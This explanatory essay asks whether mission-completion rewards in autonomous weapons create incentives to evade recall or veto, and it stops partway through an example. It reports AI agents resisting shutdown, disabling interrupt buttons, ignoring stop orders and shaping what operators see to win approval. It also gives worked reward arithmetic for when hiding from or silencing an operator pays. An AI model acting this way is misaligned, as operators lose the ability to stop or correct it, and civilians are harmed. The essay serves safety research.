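# Do Mission-Completion Rewards Lead Autonomous Weapons to Evade Recall or Veto?

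## Recall, veto and reward in an autonomous weapon

A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft built around a warhead. It circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives and explodes. Unlike an artillery shell, it gives its operator time to change their mind after launch. The Switchblade 600, an American model designed to destroy armoured vehicles, can fly for more than 40 minutes and sprint at 185 km/h, according to *Switchblade® 600*, a product page from its maker, AeroVironment. It sends live video to its operator.

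Suppose a munition of this type is diving on a truck and is 250 metres away, about five seconds from impact at sprint speed. On the video, the operator sees civilians climbing down from the back of the truck and orders the munition to break off and come back. The Switchblade has a control for this, which AeroVironment (2020) calls "wave-off". It lets the operator cancel an attack within seconds of impact and send the munition in again later. Now suppose the software flying the munition was trained in a simulator, where it earned points for each target destroyed. Whether it would obey, or whether its training might have produced behaviour that makes the order fail, depends partly on which order the operator gives and partly on how the software acquired its behaviour.

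### Who acts by default

People often use the phrase "a human can stop it" loosely to describe five arrangements for human control, which differ most in what happens when the human does nothing.

| Term | What the human does | What happens if the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Gives a "yes" without which an attack cannot go ahead | No attack |
| Veto | Gives a "no" to a particular attack | The weapon attacks |
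| Recall | Orders a weapon already under way to stop its mission and return, loiter or destroy itself harmlessly | The mission continues |
| Deactivation | Switches off the weapon or one of its functions | The weapon keeps running |
| Lost link | Can do nothing, because the radio connection has failed | The weapon follows whatever behaviour people set for that event |

The distinction between approval and veto comes from research on how people supervise machines. The roboticist Noel Sharkey applied it to weapons in a five-level scale. At level 3, a program selects the target and a human must approve the attack, while at level 4 the human has only "restricted time to veto" (Sharkey 2018, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*). Sharkey rejects both levels, level 4 because the short window leaves no time for doubt and the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes. Amoroso and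 Tamburrini (2019) keep the scale but redefine level 4 so that a human supervisor can override the program's choices and abort the attack, even after it has started. Military writers usually refer to a human "in the loop" (roughly, approval) or "on the loop" (roughly, veto). DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites the label "human-out-of-the-loop" for weapons that select targets and deliver force with no human input.

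The same aircraft can operate under a rule that lets a human veto an attack or one that requires a human to approve it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, able to step in if something goes wrong. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that once the drone has found a possible target, the operator must still decide whether to engage or abort.

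A single weapon can also combine several of these controls. The Switchblade needs a human to complete an arming sequence, which is a form of approval. Its wave-off is a veto when it cancels one dive and leaves the munition circling for another. If the operator then abandons the mission, that is a recall. Seapower describes this second use, in which the operator aborts the mission because non-combatants are too close to the target. A "return" does not always end in a landing. The smaller Switchblade 300 cannot be reused, so when its battery runs down without a target, the operator can only destroy it in flight, as the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* notes. Other loitering munitions, such as the Israeli Rotem, can fly back for their crews to collect.

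A recall is an order that the weapon's own software has to carry out by registering the message, turning the aircraft and flying it somewhere safe. Deactivation, which is easily confused with recall, removes the software's ability to act, for instance by cutting power, and an aircraft whose autopilot has stopped comes down wherever it is. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways, but disengaging an aircraft in flight requires different things of it than deactivating it.

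When a weapon loses its data link, whether it continues its attack has in effect already been decided. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600 could keep chasing a target the operator had selected even after losing the connection, when the operator could no longer call off the attack. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes that a munition should lose its permission to engage as soon as its datalink drops, but might keep permission to navigate, sense, relay data or return to a designated area. Oktenli adds that permission to engage should not return the moment the link does, since an enemy who jams in pulses could otherwise control when the weapon may fire. A flight that begins under an operator's veto can end under a lost-link rule because, as Hall (2017) observes in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*,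 a weapon's degree of autonomy can vary as it moves in and out of contact with its operators.

### How a machine learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains software, called the agent, by scoring what it does. The agent starts in a *state*, which is its situation as far as its inputs reveal it. It takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (a number that may be positive or negative), and enters a new state. An *episode* is one complete run, from the start until success, failure or a time limit. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Training adjusts the policy over many episodes to raise the total reward, without specifying the correct action.

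One military example with public scoring rules comes from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. In *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*, Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024) trained an agent for the THeMIS, a tracked ground vehicle that Ukraine uses to evacuate casualties and clear routes. The agent handled cyber defence, not targeting. Simulated attackers kept switching components such as the brake or the generator on or off, and the agent had to undo the damage so that the vehicle reached its destination in time. In the simpler of two experiments, the agent could turn a component on, turn one off, or do nothing.

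The agent earned 1 point for each time step the vehicle spent driving, plus another if the agent left the controls alone. It lost 10 points for meddling with a component while the vehicle was driving. For each step the vehicle stood still, the agent lost 1 point, or 2 if it also did nothing about it. It earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for running out of time. The 50 points are a mission-completion reward in the strict sense, a training score given for reaching the mission's goal. No points depended on orders from an operator.

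The 50 points for arriving were a small part of the available reward. The goal lay at step 800, and the vehicle was allowed up to 1,800 steps. If it advanced one position per step and no attack disturbed it, a perfect run would earn 1,600 points for driving and 50 for arriving. Designers often add step-by-step rewards because an agent rewarded only at the end gets little guidance along the way.

Discounting reduces the final bonus further. Most agents do not simply add up future rewards; they weight each one by how soon it comes. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the agent learns to maximise

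r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Madsen and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for one of their agents and found that 0.9 worked well. At that value 50 points ten steps away count for about 17 now, and 50 points a hundred steps away count for about a thousandth of a point. At the start of the journey the arrival bonus is therefore almost invisible to the agent, and the steady points for driving do the work. With γ at 0.999 the same bonus, 800 steps off, would still count for about 22. The designer who picks this number is choosing how far ahead the policy takes consequences into account.

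An agent learns which actions bring reward by exploring, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. On a real vehicle this is slow and can be dangerous, so training usually happens in simulation. The Norwegian team used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every pair of state and action, and a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network. The team trained its agents in the crude simulator, where the network took about 23 minutes to complete 1.8 million steps. In the vehicle's own, more realistic simulator, a single episode took a minute or two, so training there would have taken many hours or days. The team used that simulator to test the trained agents, then connected them to a real THeMIS.

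The transfer partly worked. The agents' commands reached the vehicle and it resumed driving after attacks, but it lurched between accelerating and braking because attacks and responses alternated faster than the vehicle could react. The team did not measure how well the agents met the mission objective on the real vehicle. The trial is good evidence that a policy from a simple simulation can run on military hardware, but much weaker evidence about how closely its behaviour there matches its behaviour in simulation.

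Developers commonly *freeze* a policy before use, meaning they stop updating it and deploy the network as it was when training in simulation ended. A frozen policy receives no reward during a mission and loses none when an operator recalls it. Reward has its effect earlier, during training, by shaping how the policy responds to what it observes. If a system keeps learning after deployment, each mission, and each interruption of a mission, can change how it behaves in later ones.

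### Rules, learned policies and language-model planners

Only some autonomous weapons are trained with rewards. The oldest are rule-based, which means that programmers wrote down the conditions under which they act. Phalanx, the gun that defends American warships against missiles, belongs to a family of defences that, as Hall points out, have used lethal force autonomously for decades. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects radar emitters and attacks them without further instruction. New Atlas likens mission software of this older type to elaborate "if-then-else flowcharts". In a rule-based weapon, a recall is another branch in the flowchart. It can fail because the branch contains a mistake or the message never arrives, but reward has no influence on whether the weapon obeys.

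In a weapon with a learned policy, training determines how the weapon acts on what it observes, so there is no hand-written code for its response to a recall that someone could inspect. The Norwegian agent is of this type, though it defends a vehicle and does not attack anything. Learned *recognition* is different and more common. AeroVironment's *Switchblade® 600 Block 2* describes the current Switchblade as detecting and classifying people, vehicles, aircraft and ships by itself. Such a classifier typically learns from labelled images and outputs a label, but the munition's response to that label can still follow hand-written rules or an operator's command. The word "AI" in a weapon's description therefore doesn't show whether the weapon learned its actions through training. Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone that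 chose and struck its own target in a demonstration relied on a map drawn by a human. Russia's V2U munition can reportedly select and engage targets using AI, but that doesn't show whether its makers trained it on a mission score.

In the newest arrangement, the top-level planner is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, which turns a commander's words into plans and orders for machines. The best-known example is Fury, from the Silicon Valley start-up Scout AI. Scout AI reports that in a demonstration in California, a commander stated an objective, Fury drew up a plan and submitted it for approval, and it then gave tasks to a ground vehicle and several drones in ordinary language, adjusting the plan as things changed. One of the drones blew up an unarmed truck. TechSpot describes that last sequence as running without real-time human intervention. The human approval covered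 a plan, and the software settled the details of the strike afterwards. Whether that counts as approval of the attack depends on how closely the plan specified it.

Planners also learn differently. Fury uses a vision-language-action model, which turns video and a written instruction into commands for a robot. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* explains that developers build such models by further training on recordings that pair instructions with camera images and robot movements. This is closer to imitation than to learning from a score. Reward can still play a part, because developers routinely refine language models with reinforcement learning, but that reward may be for pleasing a human judge or solving a coding task and be unrelated to destroying targets.

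Real machines will often combine these designs, with a planner giving orders to a drone that has a learned classifier and a hand-written autopilot. Demand for this coordinating layer is growing. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has advanced a programme for software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). If a recall has to pass through such a layer to reach a drone, its success depends on the layer relaying it as well as on the drone obeying it.

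### Three forms of evasion

Evasion here means any conduct that makes a recall or veto less likely to be sent, received or carried out. Conduct with that effect counts even if the machine does not understand what a recall is and has nothing like a wish to avoid one.

The simplest form of evasion is ignoring the order. A munition might receive the message and dive anyway, or a planner might acknowledge a recall and keep assigning tasks to its drones. Delay can have the same effect, for example when a munition is five seconds from impact and takes six to respond.

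A weapon can also avoid communication. It might fly behind a ridge where the signal does not reach, or stop listening on the control channel. A planner that leaves the civilians out of its report is also avoiding communication, and the operator will not veto an attack that looks unobjectionable. Avoiding communication is the hardest form of evasion to identify from outside, because flying low and keeping radio silence are also ordinary ways to survive. Madsen and colleagues mention covertness as a reason a military vehicle may do without a link to its operator.

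The most drastic form is disabling the means of veto, by destroying a relay, corrupting the control software or attacking the operator. It is also the most famous, because of a US Air Force official's 2023 story about a rogue drone. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) reported that the story was a thought experiment. Disabling the means of veto requires far more capability than the other two forms, which require only that the machine change its flight path or that its policy disregard an input.

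A munition can fail to return because of jamming or a broken receiver, so its failure to return does not by itself show that it evaded recall. The early Switchblade pursued its target after losing the link, as its designers intended.

Researchers disagree about whether mission-completion rewards produce evasion. Some regard it as the default for any sufficiently capable agent that scores only by finishing missions. Others think designers can remove the tendency, but disagree about how. Their proposals are to leave the machine uncertain of its objective, to choose a learning method in which interruptions do not affect what the machine learns, or to give recall credit, a reward for obeying a recall that makes up for the mission points lost. More sceptical researchers think real weapons have neither the means nor the incentive to evade their operators. Some who accept the theory consider it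 irrelevant because faults, jamming and commanders' choices usually prevent recall before a weapon could evade it.

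## The case that mission rewards teach a weapon to evade recall

The view that evasion is the default became famous largely through Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in May 2023, Hamilton described a drone that the Air Force had trained in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final "go" or "no-go". The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* reports that, in his account, the drone earned points for each site it destroyed. Sometimes the operator confirmed a threat but told the drone to leave it alone, which kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

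On 2 June, Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied that the service had ever run such a simulation. According to Demarest, Stefanek said people had probably taken an anecdote out of context. The same day, the Royal Aeronautical Society published a correction in which Hamilton said he had misspoken and called the story a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) found no evidence for the original version and could not establish where the thought experiment came from. The story is therefore no evidence of how trained drones behave. Hamilton still stood by the reasoning, saying the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the story described "a plausible outcome".

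### Why reaching a goal requires staying switched on

In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016, *The Off-Switch Game*). The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why that might not be simple in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), arguing that even AI systems with harmless goals would need careful design to keep them from behaving harmfully.

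Omohundro's best-known example, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot that scores only by winning games of chess. It can't win games while unplugged, so preventing anyone from unplugging it raises its expected score. If the robot predicts that its owner will keep trying, permanently stopping the owner raises the expected score further, and the score includes no penalty for murder. Even without a fear of death, then, the robot has an *instrumental reason* to stay switched on, meaning a reason to do something only because it helps to reach another goal.

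Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, makes the same point about a robot sent for coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Russell thinks designers can't solve this by adding everything else people care about to the robot's score, because nobody can list every goal, exception and caveat or weight them all correctly, as Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports. This matters for recall because operators often call a munition back over something the score left out, such as civilians climbing down from a truck. If designers could write every such case into the score, the munition could learn to turn away without being recalled.

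The philosopher Elliott Thornley has turned the argument into a theorem, which Thorstad sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or act to make a press less likely. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), that it plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it is indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button if the results are the same. If such an agent prefers the outcome it expects if the button stays unpressed, it will reliably act to prevent the press. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, adds that agents of this kind will often do so "even at a cost".

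A score that counts only destroyed targets fits the assumption about tampering exactly, because two missions that destroy the same targets earn the same points regardless of what happened to the radio. Thorstad objects that the general argument needs further assumptions about what else an agent values, but a score with only one component leaves little room for competing goals.

### When evasion pays

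Suppose a munition's training score pays 100 points for destroying the target and nothing if the operator recalls it. The munition succeeds in 80% of the missions that it flies to the end, and operators recall 20% of missions. A detour behind a ridge would block the recall signal, at a cost of 3 points in time and fuel. A policy that stays in contact and obeys earns, on average,

(1 − 0.2) × 0.8 × 100 = 64 points.

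A policy that always takes the detour earns

0.8 × 100 − 3 = 77 points.

Training therefore favours the detour. For the general rule, let V be the expected value of a mission that runs to its end (here 80), q the probability of recall and c the cost of evasion. Obeying earns (1 − q)V and evading earns V − c, so evading earns more when

qV > c.

In the example, qV is 16 points, more than five times the 3 points lost by taking the detour. Evasion would still raise the expected reward if operators recalled only one mission in 25. If evasion loses no points, any chance of recall is enough to favor it. Even a detour that only halved the chance of recall would raise the expected reward, because it would save 8 points and lose 3.

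The rule assumes that operators recall good and bad missions alike. If they instead mostly recall munitions that have lost their target and have only a 10% chance of success, each of those missions has an expected score of 10 points. Recalls then lower the policy's average score by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, so a detour that loses 3 points would not raise it. The incentive to evade recall is greatest when operators call off attacks that are about to achieve what the score counts as success, as with the truck and the civilians.

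The discount factor also matters, because the detour loses points immediately and the reward comes later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected gain of 16 points shrinks to less than 3 if the reward is 16 or more steps away. With 0.999, it stays above 3 for more than 1,600 steps. A low discount factor therefore gives a policy little incentive to prepare its evasion early in a flight, but it doesn't weaken the incentive to ignore an order just before impact.

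Once a recall has arrived, obeying it earns nothing, while carrying on earns up to 80 points. If ignoring the order carried a 3-point penalty, the policy would lose those points only on the 20% of missions in which an order came, for an average of 79.4. Hiding behind the ridge earns 77, so if the policy itself has to carry out the recall, ignoring the order, the simplest form of evasion, scores best. A designer can make the order impossible to ignore by adding something outside the policy, such as a separate autopilot that takes over on command. Hiding then becomes worthwhile because it stops the order from arriving.

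In Hamilton's story the trainers deducted points for killing the operator. Such a penalty discourages only one method of evasion. Preventing every recall is worth 16 points in the example, so a 20-point penalty would make killing the operator a net loss, but the 3-point detour would be as worthwhile as before. The designers would have to make every method lose more than 16 points, including methods they had not thought of. Some methods are hard to penalise at all because they have other uses, such as flying low, which also helps a munition survive. The designers could instead reduce what the policy loses by obeying, which is the purpose of recall credit.

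### An agent that learned to disable its button

The inequality describes what an ideal maximiser would do, but real training often doesn't produce one. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) tested whether an ordinary learning agent would discover evasion in a *grid world*, a simple simulation in which an agent moves from square to square.

The agent earned 10 points for every step it spent on a blue square, which stood for doing its job, and lost 1 point for every step anywhere else. A simulated human walked a fixed route that passed a big red button. When the human reached the button, the agent lost control of its movements and a remote control drove it away from the blue square in a random direction. It regained control once the human moved on. If the agent performed a "disable" action on the button's square, the human could no longer interrupt it. Riedl and Harrison trained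 the agent with Q-learning for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

With no interruptions, the agent learned to walk straight to the blue square and stay there, which earned 9,967 points. When the human began using the button only after training, the agent never disabled it. It returned to the blue square after each of 50 interruptions and finished with 5,655 points. When the interruptions happened during training, the agent learned to detour to the button, disable it and then start work, which earned 9,945 points.

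The agent loses 11 points for each step off the blue square, including the 10 it fails to earn, so the 22-point gap between 9,945 and 9,967 equals two extra steps. Those two steps earned the agent 4,290 more points than the one that remained subject to interruptions. In the inequality, the gain was nearly 200 times the loss.

*The Law of Stop* holds that AI differs from ordinary machinery in its capacity to model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. Riedl and Harrison's agent learned to defeat its stop button without modeling it. Its table of values held no predictions about what would happen next. The agent occasionally tried actions at random, and in some trial one of them disabled the button. That trial earned more reward, which shifted the stored values, so the agent repeated the action in later trials. For the same reason, hiding the button from the agent's sensors doesn't prevent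 this. An agent that happens to lock a door can learn that locking it leads to higher scores without ever detecting the button on the other side.

Riedl and Harrison's remedy was to put the agent in a simulation during each interruption, where it still stood on the blue square and earned points. Because interruptions no longer lost it any points, the agent left the button alone. The remedy depended on keeping the agent in the simulation until a copy of its policy had walked its body back to the blue square. Without that step, the agent lost a few points on each walk back. It still left the button alone in the original layout, but when the researchers moved the button by one square and dropped the 1-point penalty, it disabled the button every time. Even a small loss from interruption can be enough to teach evasion if evading loses the agent few points.

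The experiment is good evidence that standard training can produce unintended evasion, but weaker evidence that it would do so in a weapon, because Riedl and Harrison supplied the disable action and put the button close to the agent's route. They note that the agent takes much longer to discover a more distant button. A munition can learn to hide behind ridges only if the ridges in its simulator block radio signals. Likewise, the drone in Hamilton's story could have learned to bomb the tower only if a programmer had made the tower destructible and routed the operator's orders through it.

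The results also give weapon designers a difficult choice about whether to include recalls in training. A policy trained without recalls has had no chance to learn to evade them, and if its developers freeze it before use, it resembles the agent that complied with 50 interruptions. But that agent complied only because the button took control away from it. A munition that has to carry out the recall itself would have no training in how to respond to the order. Including recalls in the simulator would provide that training, but if the score rewards only completed missions, the policy would learn to evade them.

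### Language models that carry on after a stop order

For weapons with a language-model planner, the closest evidence comes from tests on software agents. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, took recordings of agents doing programming and other computer tasks, inserted an order to stop, and recorded what each of seven language models did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the order's digital signature. In 63,000 tests, the average rate of noncompliance ranged from 0.8% to 3.6%, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for a single model on one set was 11.7%, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B.

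Some models confirmed that an order was genuine and still carried on. In one case Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it, and its stated reason was that its work was finished but not yet submitted. In between 12% and 26% of the non-compliant responses, the stated reason was that the task came first, which fits the instrumental argument. Other responses fit it less well. On the tasks where Qwen did worst, the most common explanation was that the order looked suspicious, and on another set about half the responses gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons do not establish its motivation.

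Suspicion of a stop order can be justified, especially in a weapon, because an enemy would gain from sending false recalls. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and planted fake stop orders in the data the models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fakes and Qwen stopped for none. But Qwen also ignored nearly half of the genuine orders on the same set of tasks.

Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found much higher rates. They gave models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to. The wording made a large difference, though. Thorstad points out that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling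 them how to let the shutdown happen. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes similar interference by a language model controlling a patrolling robot dog.

The tests show that a system built to finish tasks can put the task ahead of an order to stop, and that it may do so on one set of tasks and hardly ever on another. Nobody trained these models on a score for destroying targets, so the tests do not measure how a mission-completion reward would affect a planner.

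### What changes when an attack needs approval

Hamilton's drone needed a "go" from its operator before it could attack. If it had no way to fire without that approval, killing the operator would have ended its chances of scoring. The War Zone raised this problem at the time, asking whether the drone was supposed to be able to rewrite its own parameters. The story makes sense if the operator actually had a veto, so that the drone could attack unless told not to. It also makes sense if waiting for approval was only a learned behavior, which further training could erode.

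*The Off-Switch Game* shows with a short calculation why enforcement matters. A robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for a human's answer, or switch itself off. Acting is worth U and switching off is worth 0. Suppose the human says yes with probability p, and the robot treats the answer as a chance event unrelated to whether the action is good. Waiting is then worth pU. If U is positive, waiting is worth less than acting at once unless the human is certain to say yes. A policy trained only on mission points is in this position, because a "no" loses it points without changing what a destroyed target is worth.

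If approval is enforced outside the agent, the agent can no longer act at once. A separate circuit that the agent cannot alter could, for example, keep the warhead unarmed until a coded "yes" arrives. The agent can then only request approval or give up, and if it silences the operator, nobody can approve the request. The table applies the earlier numbers to an operator who approves 80% of requests, vetoes 20% of attacks, or does both in turn.

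| Control over the attack | Average score if the policy leaves the operator alone | Average score if it silences the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Veto: the attack goes ahead unless the operator objects | 64 | 77 |
| Approval, enforced outside the agent | 64 | −3 |
| Enforced approval, followed by a veto until impact | 51.2 | 61.6, if it waits until it has approval |

The bottom row is closest to weapons like the Switchblade, which has an arming sequence and a wave-off. Once the policy has approval, it can again get more reward by losing contact. Designers can remove that incentive by making the approval lapse when the link fails, as Burak Oktenli proposes. Approval of a whole plan, like the approval Scout AI's Fury received before its demonstration strike, leaves a longer period in which losing contact would increase the reward.

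Enforced approval also creates an incentive to win more approvals. Suppose the policy can raise the approval rate from 80% to 95% by changing what the operator sees, again losing 3 points. Its average score rises from 64 to 0.95 × 80 − 3 = 73. Influencing the operator raises the average score whenever the increase in the approval rate, multiplied by V, exceeds the points lost. A planner that writes the target summary could leave out the civilians or overstate its confidence that the truck is military. A munition that sends live video can change less of what the operator sees, but it could approach from an angle that hides the back of the truck, or request approval so late that the operator has only seconds to look. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever reports and approaches happened to win approval.

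Finding better targets also wins approvals, and an operator who judges accurately will reward that more than a slanted report. But operators do not always judge accurately. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that the effectiveness of human approval varies with workload, interface design, familiarity and time. If approval becomes a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its rules state. The effect on a weapon's policy depends on who approves its requests in training. The policy cannot learn to exploit a simulated operator who approves requests at a fixed rate. If developers use real operators, or a realistic model of them, the policy can learn which omissions they tend to miss and when they are too busy to check.

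## The case that a weapon unsure of its objective will accept a veto

A munition trained only on mission points loses points when its operator vetoes a strike, and it learns nothing from the veto about what the strike is worth. In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that does learn from a veto. Its objective is whatever a human values, but it is uncertain what that is and treats the human's choices as evidence. Russell explained in Scientific American that such a robot benefits from being switched off, because the human reaches for the switch to prevent a mistake.

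### The off-switch game

The robot moves first and can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. Acting at once includes any way of bypassing the human, such as disabling the switch. U is again the action's value, this time to the human, and may be negative.

| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would allow the action | Payoff if the human would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
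| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Human and robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows U. The robot has a probability distribution over it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the incentive to defer, Δ, as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the expected value and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U.

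Theorem 1 assumes a rational human, who allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Δ is then never negative, so waiting is never a mistake. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, Δ is strictly positive, because waiting keeps every good outcome and turns every bad one into zero. This holds however confident the robot is, as long as it is not certain. The result is a version of a standard theorem in decision theory that free information cannot lower the expected payoff of someone who uses it well.

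Under Corollary 1, if a robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational. The human can't teach the robot anything, so any chance that the human will block an action the robot rates as good makes waiting worse than acting.

### The same game as a strike decision

Let a munition have a truck in view. There is a 90% chance that the strike is worth +10 and a 10% chance that it is worth −40, because civilians are on board. Its options are worth:

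- striking at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5
- deferring to a perfect operator: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- aborting: 0

The incentive to defer is 9 − 5 = 4, which is exactly the expected loss that the operator prevents (0.1 × 40).

Now suppose the munition has a fixed mission score of +10 for every kill. By that score, striking at once is worth 10. Deferring is also worth 10 if the operator never objects, so the munition gains nothing by asking. If the operator vetoes the one strike in ten that would kill civilians, deferring is worth 9, and each of those vetoes counts as an operator's mistake. The real value of striking at once is still 5, but training does not reflect this. A fixed mission score therefore puts the weapon in the position of Corollary 1, where the evasion inequality applies in full.

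*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) calls an objective of this kind "settled" and argues that human override lowers the expected attainment of almost any settled goal, including harmless ones. The incentive reverses for an agent that is uncertain. Under Clark's definition, a settled agent also gives the override no credit for correcting its own errors in pursuing the goal. Doubt about the facts can therefore reverse the incentive just as doubt about values does, and the arithmetic is the same. This matters for weapons because a munition could have an exact objective, +10 for a military truck and −40 for a truck with civilians on it, and still be uncertain which of the two it has detected.

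The proposal is less exotic than it sounds, since target classifiers commonly output a confidence level. But the objective has to penalize bad strikes. If every kill earns +10, doubt about who is in a truck doesn't change what the munition does.

### Tired, hurried, jammed and impersonated operators

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in an autonomous car. The car should not offer the toddler a big red off switch, because the value of deferring to a person depends on how good that person's judgement is.

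A general formula for this comes from Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. It allows for any pattern of human error. Call e the share of good strikes that the operator wrongly blocks and f the share of bad strikes that the operator wrongly allows. In the strike example, deferring is then worth

9(1 − e) − 4f

and it beats striking at once, which is worth 5, when 9e + 4f is less than 4. If the operator never lets a bad strike through, the limit on e is 4/9. An operator who blocks more than about 44% of good strikes makes acting alone the better policy, even for a munition that shares the operator's values completely.

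| Operator | Good strikes the operator blocks | Bad strikes the operator allows | Value of deferring (striking at once: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 9 |
| Slightly erratic | 27% | 2% | 6.5 |
| Very erratic | 40% | 17% | 4.7 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% | 5 |

The two erratic operators follow Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of human error, in which people err less often when more is at stake. The very erratic operator stays below the 4/9 limit on blocked strikes but still fails the test, because the bad strikes it approves also count. An operator who approves everything gives the munition no reason to bypass the veto, but the veto then protects no one.

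The 4/9 limit depends on the munition's confidence that a strike would be good. If that confidence rises from 90% to 99% and the values stay the same, striking at once is worth 9.5 and deferring to a perfect operator is worth 9.9. Deferring then scores better only if the operator wrongly blocks less than about 4% of good strikes. If an operator who wrongly blocks one good strike in ten issues a veto, the munition's estimated chance of a good strike would still be 91%, and it would score better by continuing the dive. Better target recognition, which every manufacturer wants, therefore weakens the incentive to obey unless the penalty for a bad strike also rises. Raising the penalty from 40 to 400 returns the limit to about 40%.

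Time pressure is a large part of the problem in air defence. Defense One (2015) reported that at least 30 countries had fielded defences, including the Aegis and Patriot systems, that can run autonomously under human supervision, because attacking aircraft and missiles arrive so fast. An operator with seconds to judge an attack may block whatever looks doubtful, which raises e, or let everything through, which raises f. Tiredness can also raise either e or f.

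The basic game also ignores the time it takes to ask. If the delay lowers the value of a strike by more than 4 points, for instance because the truck reaches a tunnel, the munition does better not to ask. Robotics researchers already train machines on this trade-off. A household robot might ask its user which cup to fetch, and *PACT* (2026) describes robots that learn to ask when their estimated need for an answer exceeds the penalty for interrupting the human divided by the penalty for acting wrongly. If the delay loses 4 points and a bad strike loses 40, that ratio is 10%, the same as the munition's chance of being wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that deferring is most valuable before an agent commits itself. For a loitering munition, that means asking while it circles, when a late answer loses little.

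Under an approval rule, jamming that cuts off the operator in more than 4/9 of cases gives the munition a reason to act without approval, if it physically can, because silence blocks the strike. Under a veto rule, silence lets the strike proceed, so even if jamming blocks every veto, deferring is worth 5, the same as striking at once. An uncertain munition therefore has no incentive to bypass a veto that jamming has weakened, but this does not protect the civilians on the truck, because the strike goes ahead whenever the veto is blocked.

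Impersonation is worse, because an enemy can choose which strikes to cancel. The enemy will forge vetoes to protect military trucks, and each forgery raises e. Once more than 4/9 of good strikes receive forged vetoes, the munition scores better by ignoring all vetoes, including genuine ones. Authenticating orders therefore saves individual strikes and also preserves the statistical link between vetoes and bad strikes, on which the incentive to obey depends.

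Uncertainty does remove the munition's incentive to hide from the operator, as long as the munition itself carries out the veto. If it can receive a veto and then disregard it, receiving the veto can't lower its expected score, so it gains nothing by flying behind a ridge. The incentive returns if a separate autopilot enforces every veto and the operator's error rate is above the limit.

### Sensor data that the operator lacks

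The argument so far assumes that the operator knows everything relevant to the strike. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that a robot sometimes does best by bypassing the switch, even when it shares the human's objective and the human is perfectly rational.

The paper's example concerns an assistant that deletes files, but the same payoffs can describe a strike on a truck. The operator knows from headquarters whether a village still has residents or has become an enemy ammunition depot. The munition detects whether the truck is on the open road or already in the village. The four combinations are equally likely, and not striking has a payoff of 0.

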